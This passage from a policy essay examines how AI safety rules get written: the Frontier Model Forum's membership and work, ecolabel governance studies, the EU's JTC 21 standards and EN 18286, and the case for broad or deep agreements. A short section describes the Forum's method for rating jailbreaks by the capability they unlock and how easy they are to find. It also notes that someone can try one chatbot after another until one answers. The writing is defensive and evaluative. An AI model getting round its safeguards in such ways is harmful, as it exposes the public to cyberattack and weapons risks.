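Several of the same companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has no civil society members. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a six-person board with one executive from each company, most of them responsible for policy or public affairs. xAI and Nvidia, which later signed the White House pledge, were not on the list. The Forum describes itself as "industry-supported" and had operating revenue of about $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

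To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The safety requirement should make it easier to agree on strict texts, because it can exclude the least willing developers. But the Forum's guidance then comes from companies that already take some care, without more reckless developers taking part.

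Most of the Forum's work is technical:

- It publishes papers on evaluating models, setting risk thresholds and protecting models from theft. A paper from May 2025 describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.
- In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.
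- It manages the AI Safety Fund, which companies and philanthropists pay for. The fund has supported outside research, including a set of 322 questions that test whether a model can help with practical virology.
- It recently released a method for rating jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, when they could help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and use.

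The biology paper is relevant because the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own threshold. If the Forum's members agree on a common one, they will have partly filled that gap without involving any outsiders. However, the paper offers only initial guidance on how to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

External biosafety experts attend the Frontier Model Forum's working group on biology, and anyone can comment on the Forum's method for rating jailbreaks until 21 December 2026. The Forum promises in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* to review these comments "in consultation with our members" and use the relevant ones. An independent expert may therefore improve the method considerably, but has no vote if the member companies prefer a less demanding version.

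### Do industry sponsors write weaker rules?

AI bodies are too few for a useful statistical comparison, but there are hundreds of ecolabels, the seals that certify products as better for the environment. *The institutional design of ecolabels* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2017) compared 189 of them. Industry associations sponsored 41, governments sponsored 31, and independent groups, such as environmental charities and standard-setting organisations, sponsored 117. The labels' managers reported in surveys whether their labels had each of seven rules.

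| Rule | Industry | Government | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply performance data | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| The label assesses environmental or social impacts | 46% | 71% | 70% |
| Companies must improve over time | 44% | 61% | 62% |
| A third party carries out audits | 49% | 68% | 64% |
| A third party certifies products | 54% | 55% | 68% |
| Companies must report how they correct failures | 68% | 65% | 80% |
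| Audits or assessments are public | 24% | 36% | 38% |

Industry labels were the most likely to ask for data but the least likely to act on it. They trailed independent labels by 14 to 24 percentage points on assessing impacts, requiring improvement, and using outside auditors and certifiers, and these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between government and industry labels is less certain, because only the gap on assessing impacts was statistically significant.

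The real gap may be larger. Industry labels made up about 30% of the eligible population but 22% of the sample, and Darnall and colleagues suspect that managers of weak labels were less willing to answer. But the survey recorded only whether a rule existed, so a label that requires independent auditors to confirm a very low standard would do well. The results therefore reflect how compliance is checked more than how strict the standards are.

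Other studies give more mixed results. In *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, van der Ven (2015) scored 123 ecolabelling organisations on 38 recommended practices, such as openness and balanced participation. Organisations that partnered with environmental groups scored higher, but those with industry funding scored no lower than the rest. This is somewhat reassuring about secretariats funded by companies, though the scores measure procedure, and organisations with equally good procedures could set very different standards. *Choose Your Own Adventure!* (2022), a book chapter on more than 50 agricultural labels, found that labels with broader participation put more emphasis on public benefits, and that the laxer labels were not typically sponsored by industry.

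The studies support involving independent groups more clearly than they support excluding companies. Even the evidence for involving independent groups is only a correlation, and environmental groups may avoid labels that look likely to be weak.

### Whose comments change a standard

Hamish van der Ven's *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (2022) later came closer to measuring influence directly. Van der Ven collected 7,945 public comments on eight standards for products ranging from farmed trout to jewellery. Research assistants recorded who sent each comment and what it asked for, then checked whether the next version of the standard had changed accordingly.

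Industry sent two-thirds of the comments with a name attached, but its comments were no more likely to succeed than anyone else's. 92% of comments led to no visible change. A comment's content mattered more than its sender. Requests to weaken a standard were more likely to succeed than requests to strengthen it, and they were also more common.

A standards organisation needs companies to adopt its standard, so it has a reason to listen to warnings that a rule is too hard to follow. That could explain why small firms, which mostly asked for weaker or clearer rules, did slightly better than other commenters. Some of the weakened rules may have been unworkable, and the study can't distinguish sensible corrections from harmful ones. It also can't detect private influence before the first draft came out, when a large company may already have got what it wanted. Still, the results suggest that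 campaigners would gain less than they might hope from an equal share of the comments.

### More members, or more vetoes?

There is a good case for giving companies a large part in writing AI safety rules. They know which tests are practical and how their safeguards fail, and some of that knowledge isn't public. A ministry writing the Forum's jailbreak ratings alone would have to guess at what the companies' security staff see every week. Companies also have to carry out the rules. Do Not Track failed largely because the advertisers who would have had to obey it had left the drafting.

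But a company can explain why a test doesn't work without having the power to block the rule that requires it. The argument that companies are more likely to adopt rules they helped draft applies mainly to voluntary texts, and even then it supports inviting the companies that will follow the rules. The facial recognition talks suggest that trade associations can be a poor substitute for those companies.

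Whether adding critics helps depends on how the group decides. Suppose a campaign group, F, joins members A to E from the earlier example and wants the strictest testing level, 10. Under unanimity, the ceiling stays at 3 because A keeps its veto. If a two-thirds majority is enough, adding F raises the ceiling from 7 to 10, because C, D, E and F have the four votes required and no longer need B.

F can still be useful under unanimity if it persuades A, or embarrasses A by making A's refusal public. People with direct experience may be especially good at this. A farm worker might know that the manager hides the dangerous equipment before every audit, which a company delegate may never have heard. If F does neither, its seat lets it speak but doesn't change what A will accept.

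In theory, a consensus rule also gives critics who take part a veto over weak texts. This is valuable if they think a weak code is worse than none, perhaps because it makes a law less likely. In practice, their veto may be much weaker than a company's. The NTIA's participants could not write a consent rule without the companies that would have to follow it, but they could finish a text without the privacy groups. Under the IEC's definition, sustained opposition from an important group should prevent consensus. The privacy groups were surely important to a discussion about privacy, but once they had left, the others could agree among themselves.

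## The European standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act already sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. These duties are due to apply even if Europe's AI standards committee, JTC 21, never finishes its work. Companies on the committee therefore can't avoid new duties by refusing every proposal, as companies in the American facial recognition talks could. Committee members can influence only what the duties mean in practice.

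EU product laws set "essential requirements" and give companies some freedom in how to meet them, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. Under the AI Act, for example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but legislators didn't say how much risk that is. The committee still has to decide. It could set a demanding test, or merely require a company to discuss whether the risk is acceptable and record its conclusion.

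### From request to Official Journal

The process starts when the European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, a request listing the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. In its guidance on the AI standards, the Commission lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. JTC 21 divides the drafting among its working groups. The experts in these groups represent themselves and their employers rather than a country, and try to reach consensus.

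The national standards bodies of 34 European countries then hold a public enquiry. Anyone can comment on the draft, and the national bodies vote on it. They normally vote again on the final text, in what CEN and CENELEC call the formal vote. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect until that reference is published.

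By October 2026, one AI standard, EN 18286, had completed the full standards process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company must have for developing its AI systems properly and monitoring them after sale.

| Stage | Who decides | What happened with EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | May 2023 |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group | Unanimous agreement on 14 October 2025 |
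| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Closed on 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Could be skipped if the enquiry vote was positive |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | Summer 2026 |
| Official Journal reference | The Commission | October 2026 |

The November issue of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports the working group's agreement. The summer publication date comes from a German consultancy's blog post, Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. The Commission announced the Official Journal reference on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

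The reference gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it follows EN 18286. A national authority that doubts the company's quality management has to show that this quality management breaks the law. Without the standard, the company would have to show that it complies. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so EN 18286 doesn't help the company show that its rankings are accurate or unbiased.

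A company may comply without following the standard. But the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. She also noted that the EU's Court of Justice treats these standards as part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

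None of this yet applies to the general-purpose models that frontier AI developers sell. The Commission has not requested standards for them and relies on a code of practice instead, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identifies 143. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16% and civil society for 9%.

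The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It added that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that civil society was better represented than in other areas of product safety. But in February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

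Consultants could explain the whole difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them with the companies because they don't have to disclose publicly whose interests they represent, but a self-employed consultant filling in the questionnaire might reasonably have chosen "independent". If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted all 24 consultants as non-corporate, the corporate share would have been 38% instead of 55%. Outsiders can't check how the questionnaire classified consultants, because the results are on an internal platform.

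The two counts also covered different people. The Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts in January 2025, so the online search missed at least a quarter of them. The search may also have overrepresented consultants, who have good reason to advertise their role. The questionnaire was voluntary and came from a task group chaired by a trade union representative, so civil society experts may have been keener to reply than those working for companies. The official membership list can't resolve the difference because it records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

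Even a perfect count of members would not show who has influence. One official on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. National bodies cast the votes, and some of their committees appear to be more dominated by companies than JTC 21 is by either count. Corporate Europe Observatory found two civil society members among the 89 on the British committee. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who supported the same position and turned out to have the same line manager.

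EU law recognises one organisation each for small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. These organisations receive public funding but have no vote at the European level. At a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event in January, ETUC, the trade union organisation, said it could vote only through the 34 national bodies and didn't have enough experts to send one to each. It said its right to submit a formal opinion had "limited teeth". ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards in all fields.

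These organisations do have some influence in JTC 21, however. The one for small firms leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A group's leader usually judges whether it has reached consensus, so this position may give the organisation more influence than several ordinary seats would. But small firms' interests don't always match the public's, since these firms may also want rules that are cheap to follow.

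### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission replied that the rules for expert groups would not work here because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a sensible objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but the committee could publish its members' employers without excluding anybody. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and that the two bodies' internal procedures are their own business.

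In April 2026, Anjinho asked for a meeting about openness. As she noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Court had ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards once the Commission has approved them. The Court had not decided whether this right also covers minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

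The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions. Her office publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

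The decision covers only the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman has no power over private standards bodies, so it doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced. It also doesn't support the claim that companies write the law unchecked, since Anjinho thought the Commission's review was genuine.

### What the Commission refused

The dispute that preceded EN 18286 is the best evidence that the review matters. ISO and the IEC had published an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Adopting it for the AI Act would have saved a lot of work, and multinational companies like to follow one standard everywhere. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for its adoption. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and also served as JTC 21's editor on the subject.

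The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's quality-management requirement, partly because "risk" in the standard means risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects some loan applicants. A bank thinking about organisational risk would worry about lawsuits and lost customers, and it might decide that the problem wasn't worth fixing if few applicants were likely to complain. Under the Act, the bank must also consider the harm to the applicants.

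JTC 21 then went through the subject line by line, keeping the international wording where it fitted and departing from it elsewhere. The expert also told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying had often kept ISO and IEC texts on AI at the level of recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. A European standard can give a presumption of conformity only through requirements. The expert was anonymous and had taken a side, but the Commission has confirmed the mismatch over risk. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, said more mildly, on the record, that many participants preferred best practice to "enforceable requirements".

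CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 out for public enquiry in November 2025 and may still adopt it as an ordinary European standard. A company could then follow it or be certified against it, but would not get a presumption of conformity by doing so.

The Commission has intervened in other drafts too. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed everything JTC 21 had written for the Act. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Their checklist covered, among other things, whether the text left room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could repeat the tests and get an objective result. A reviewer using it would probably object to a phrase like "as appropriate", which helped sixteen companies to agree in Seoul.

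Later that year, the Commission told the committee that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. The December issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission's comments on the cybersecurity draft led to a comprehensive rewrite.

In the earlier example's terms, the Commission is a veto player that objects to weak texts. If it refuses anything below a 5, the least willing member can't get a presumption of conformity by holding the others to a 3. But the Commission judges the draft against the Act and accepts that it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Where the Act requires only that a risk be "acceptable", officials may struggle to reject a lenient standard that defines the term clearly. National governments and the European Parliament can object after the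 reference is published, but they too must argue that the standard falls short of the law.

### If the committee fails

The AI Act also lets the Commission write common specifications itself. Companies that follow them get a presumption of conformity, as they would from a harmonised standard. The Commission can therefore end a deadlock, like the neutral participant in Farrell and Simcoe's model. A member that expects the Commission to write something stricter has a good reason to settle.

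In February 2026, however, the Commission said it was not planning to develop common specifications. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission understandably wanted to keep the committee's expertise and the agreement of industry and society, but the announcement also made the threat of common specifications less useful, because a member that preferred delay could see that nobody was preparing a replacement.

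The Commission's powers may also change soon. It published an evaluation of the EU's standardisation law in June 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Attendance of third parties at the Working Party on Technical Harmonisation* (2025) shows national officials preparing to discuss a revision that October. The Commission proposed its reform a year later. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calls for easier public access to standards and clearer governance of technical committees. A new law could turn suggestions like the Ombudsman's into obligations, but governments and the European Parliament have to agree on it first, so it will probably come too late for much of the current work.

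### Missed deadlines and a smaller drafting group

CEN and CENELEC were originally due to deliver the standards by April 2025, but the Commission extended the deadline. The European Parliament's research service gives the new date as August 2025, while the standards bodies' own presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), gives August 2026. In 2025, the standards bodies told Euronews that work due that August would run into 2026, partly to "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders" (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*).

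In their presentation to national officials, the standards bodies said the work was delayed because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, building consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations overlap, because a comment from a newcomer who doesn't know the procedure may take an experienced colleague an afternoon to answer. Two drafts received a substantial number of comments in internal ballots in June 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. By December, the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft.

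In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stepped in. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them for information and final comments.
- If the national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

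Under the second change, national bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry, but a mistake found at that stage could remain in the published standard. If a consumer group found a loophole, for example, companies might be able to rely on it until the next version came out, even if everyone agreed that it was a mistake. The Commission's decision to review drafts before the enquiry is therefore important, because its officials may have no later chance to improve the first version.

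Several project leaders, the experts in charge of individual standards, wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore consensus-building. They believed that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' own rules and the basic principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The standards bodies called the measures exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS wrote in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that the accelerated drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where consensus was proving difficult. To address the experts' concerns, JTC 21's chair later drew up a plan for carrying out the decision.

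The protest was about procedure, so it doesn't show whether the small group was likely to write stricter or weaker texts. With fewer people able to object, the group might keep a demanding requirement that a larger one would have bargained away. It might also leave out the only expert who knows how a biased dataset affects disabled job applicants. The standards bodies said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment.

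The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026. As of October, only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, had appeared, and the others were still under development. The working group for EN 18286 had agreed on the text by the ordinary method on the day the boards began their meeting.

### The law waits for the standards

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Companies complained that they could not prepare without standards. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The proposal would have given reluctant members of JTC 21 a new reason to go slowly, because delaying the standards could have delayed the rules.

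The amending law the EU adopted in May 2026 sets fixed dates instead. High-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure must comply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for the postponement.

This gives companies an extra sixteen months in the first group of areas. During that time, a company selling software that ranks job applicants doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality or human oversight, and a strict standard in 2027 won't help applicants whom the software wrongly rejects before then. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still protect applicants, but they don't require the company to take the same precautions in advance.

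### Time or stringency?

Seeking consensus very probably delayed the standards. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up the start of the work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and the standards bodies named consensus-building as a cause of delay. But it is hard to say how much of the total delay it explains. Despite the late start, the quality-management standard was finished before all the others. Measuring bias or accuracy may be harder than describing good management, in which case the other standards would have been late even if committees had decided by majority vote.

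Legislators postponed the duties partly because the standards were missing, so the delay also helped weaken the law, at least for a while. No negotiator had to remove a requirement from a draft, or even want the law weakened, for this to happen.

There is much less evidence that consensus weakened the standards themselves. In the one well-documented dispute, JTC 21 produced a text closer to the Act than the one the large companies had reportedly wanted. The Commission's refusal was probably a major reason for this, and without it the committee might well have accepted the international standard.

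EN 18286 is also a poor test of stringency because it covers how a company organises its work, not how well its products perform. Hallensleben has said that standards bodies tend to focus on processes rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. This focus may come as much from committee habits or the difficulty of setting a numerical threshold as from the need for agreement.

The standards on bias, datasets, accuracy and robustness will be more revealing. The public can see drafts that reach a public enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC keep earlier versions confidential. An outsider may therefore see that a draft sets no limit on error rates, but not whether an earlier version had one or who wanted it removed. At least one omission had more to do with haste than with a veto. The group working on risk management set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks to finish its main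 standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026.

If the remaining standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to show compliance without relying on a presumption of conformity. That should encourage the more reluctant members to finish, unless they expect legislators to postpone the rules again.

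## Broad agreement on modest terms, and the case for it

An agreement that asks less of each member may reduce danger more than a stricter one with a few enthusiastic members, if its easier terms persuade more developers or governments to join. Wider membership leaves fewer outsiders to take over the risky work, and it gives members a forum in which to negotiate stricter terms later. Whether this works depends partly on how the risks from different developers combine and partly on whether modest terms attract members who would otherwise stay out.

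### Ten developers or three

Suppose ten developers each create 50 units of risk. All ten could join a broad pact and cut their risk by 10 units each, or three of them could form a narrow pact and cut theirs by 40 each. If total risk is the sum of the developers' individual risks, the narrow pact is better, because it removes 120 units and the broad one removes 100.

The narrow pact is worse than the broad one if the least careful developer sets the danger for everyone. The broad pact brings every developer down to 40 units. The narrow pact brings three developers down to 10 but leaves the other seven at 50, so the public is no safer than before.

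The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this difference in a 1983 article on public goods, which are benefits that people share whether or not they helped pay for them. He imagined an island where each resident builds a sea wall along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so nobody gains if one resident builds higher than the neighbours. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case. In his best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and one hit is enough.

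| How protection combines | Broad pact (ten cut by 10) | Narrow pact (three cut by 40) | Better pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts add up | 100 | 120 | Narrow |
| Only the smallest cut counts | 10 | 0 | Broad |
| Only the largest cut counts | 10 | 40 | Narrow |

Different AI risks belong in different rows. Harms that grow with use, such as those from biased hiring software or chatbots that give bad medical advice, roughly add up. Model theft is closer to the weakest-link case if several developers have equally capable models, because a thief can pick the company with the worst security. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can likewise try one chatbot after another until one answers. Safety research is closer to the best-shot case, since one developer can invent a better test and publish it for everybody.

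If accidents at different developers are independent, their probabilities nearly add up, so the total risk depends on more than the weakest link, even though one accident anywhere might be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose each of the ten developers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is then about 40%. The broad pact would reduce this to 33.5% if it lowered each developer's chance to 4%, while the narrow pact would do slightly better, reducing it to 32.2%, if it lowered three developers' chances to 1%. The weakest link matters most when somebody is looking for it, or when one developer is so careless that its risk is much larger than all the others'.

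The narrow pact's lead also depends on outsiders behaving as before. If safeguards make the three members' models slower or more expensive, some customers will switch to the other seven developers, whose risk will then grow. Climate economists call this leakage. The narrow pact's 20-unit lead disappears if a sixth of the risk its members cut reappears elsewhere. That is plausible because many customers can change supplier quickly, although some may prefer the safer models.

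### Why modest terms can attract members

In most economic models of environmental treaties, few countries join an ambitious agreement because each would rather let the others pay for emissions cuts. *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) argues that modest targets can lead to wider participation and a more successful treaty, though not an ideal one. An earlier working paper, *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004), sets out the logic in detail.

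Each country in the model benefits from its own emissions and suffers damage d from every unit that any country emits. A country outside the treaty emits until the benefit of one more unit falls to d. In an ambitious treaty with n members, each member counts the damage to all of them, so it stops when that benefit falls to n × d. In a modest treaty, members count only a share α of that damage and stop at α × n × d. A treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

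In one of Finus's examples, an ambitious treaty keeps only three members, because with a fourth, each would be better off leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts. If members count only 65% of their joint damage when setting their cuts, the treaty can keep five. The table uses the example's formulas and adds a ten-member treaty. One unit is the amount a country would cut purely for its own benefit, and the table shows only cuts beyond that.

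| Share of joint damage that members count | Stable membership | Extra cut per member | Total extra cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 65% | 5 | 2.25 | 11.25 |
| 35% | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |

Each member cuts more under the modest treaties because it partly counts the damage to more partners. Ten fully ambitious members would cut 9 units each, or 90 in total, but their treaty would collapse.

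This is a strong argument for modest terms, but it applies only where the easier terms bring in new members. A consensus body may soften a text to satisfy a member it already has, without gaining any others. The countries in the model are also identical and the damage depends on their total emissions, so the model doesn't cover weakest-link risks, where the harm depends on the least careful participant.

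Finus shows that when a small, ambitious treaty already exists, outsiders will join a modest replacement only if total emissions fall. Without an existing treaty, countries could settle for a modest treaty that does less good than a small, ambitious one would, although Finus thinks this unlikely. AI negotiators usually start without a strict agreement to protect them from this outcome.

Broad agreements may also be less durable. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* contrasts narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that don't, though it finds that a small coalition can grow large over time.

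### The case for private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that voluntary standards, written by consensus among companies, engineers, academics and civil society, are the best available way to govern AI. They call this a "second-best" approach and compare it with the laws that governments actually pass, which also have faults.

One of Mueller and Yoo's examples is the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 both used it to decide which models needed extra oversight. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with much less computing power. Mueller and Yoo think engineers working on the technology would notice such changes sooner than legislators. Companies in any country can also adopt a private standard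 without waiting for their governments to agree on a treaty.

Their claim about speed is less convincing for standards that need consensus, given JTC 21's missed deadlines. Mueller and Yoo admit that standards bodies recreate many of government's delays, because giving everyone a chance to comment makes people more likely to accept a standard.

Mueller and Yoo also accept that companies may ignore a standard that costs money, or move to a more lenient standards body. They rely mainly on the threat of regulation to prevent this. Existing law may also help, since a court could treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care. Mueller and Yoo expect that companies choosing a lenient body's standard would risk a public backlash if academics and campaigners stayed behind and wrote a stricter one.

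Few companies used the stricter Do Not Track text after the advertisers left, but California could legally require businesses to respect a similar signal. The threat of regulation therefore seems much more important to Mueller and Yoo's case than the threat of bad publicity. Legislators who shelve a bill because a voluntary standard exists may remove the companies' main reason to make the standard strict.

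As another safeguard, Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants rather than across all of them. They point out that under the usual definition, a body could declare consensus over civil society's objections if civil society made up 15% of participants and nearly everyone else agreed. Under their rule, the American facial recognition talks could not have produced a text after the privacy groups walked out. But the rule would also give each group a veto, so it would be better at stopping weak standards than at getting strict ones adopted.

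### Full compliance with an easy promise

Members of a modest agreement may all keep their promises without making anyone much safer. By the 1990s, many scholars had noticed that governments usually comply with treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that governments tend to sign treaties they can easily keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

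In "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define an agreement's depth as how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements are harder to keep because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of cooperating. In one example, two governments start with tariffs of 100%. They can maintain a 5% reduction if cheating leads to two periods without cooperation. Even if cheating ended cooperation forever, they couldn't maintain a reduction of more than about 37%. Perfect compliance with a modest AI pledge is therefore poor evidence that the same companies would keep a demanding one.

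In another article in 1998, the same three political scientists recommended starting with a small, committed group and admitting others as they became willing to accept its terms. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven countries ranked from most to least cooperative. If all eleven choose a common policy by majority vote, they get the sixth country's preference. If only the five most cooperative vote, they get the third country's preference, which is stricter.

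Both approaches can improve over time. Suppose the ten developers in the broad pact each add 2 units to their cuts every year. The total rises from 100 to 120, then 140, passing the narrow pact's 120 in the third year. But if the narrow pact recruits one developer a year on its original terms, it removes 120, then 160, then 200, and stays ahead as long as there are developers left to recruit. The better choice depends on whether it is easier to tighten a broad pact or enlarge a strict one. If tightening requires every member's consent, a broad pact could stay at 100 for a long time.

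Gilligan argues that the trade-off between breadth and depth arises only when all members must adopt the same policy. If obligations can differ, a reluctant country can accept a light one while the others accept heavier ones. In Gilligan's model, each country wants the others to pollute as little as possible, so it has no reason to object to their stricter terms. Members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, did not all have to meet the same emissions level. Gilligan also mentions the 1947 trade agreement GATT, which included about 60% of the world's market economies from the start and soon admitted India, even though India's policies were very protectionist.

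Giving members different obligations could work for AI testing. In the earlier example of members A to E, A could promise testing at level 3 while the others promised level 7. A might still object if it expected a regulator to later impose level 7 on everyone. And if the danger depended on whichever member tested least, A's level would still determine it. The Seoul company commitments also allow different thresholds, but each company sets its own, whereas the countries in Gilligan's model negotiate each other's obligations.

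Other research suggests that the trade-off isn't universal. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the idea too simple because agreements can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off affects a group of countries' first trade agreement but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. This gives some support to the hope that a modest first text can lead to a stricter one.

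### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Governments have twice responded to a stalemate in the CCW, the weapons forum that works by consensus, by negotiating a strict treaty elsewhere. In 1996 the CCW restricted antipersonnel landmines but did not ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The US asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, though the US, Russia, China and India did not.

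Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It started separate talks in 2007 after CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The following year, 107 countries adopted a ban in Dublin, but the same four powers stayed out.

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, which contained almost 180 million small bombs. Some of these weapons were old and might have been scrapped anyway, so the totals probably overstate the treaties' effect. The landmine ban also seems to have influenced some countries that haven't joined it. International trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped, and the Obama and Biden administrations limited American use of them outside Korea.

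But members of the treaties banning cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines could not protect themselves from what non-members did. Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine, and the US sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Fear of Russia then led some members to leave. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, and by February 2026 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the landmine treaty.

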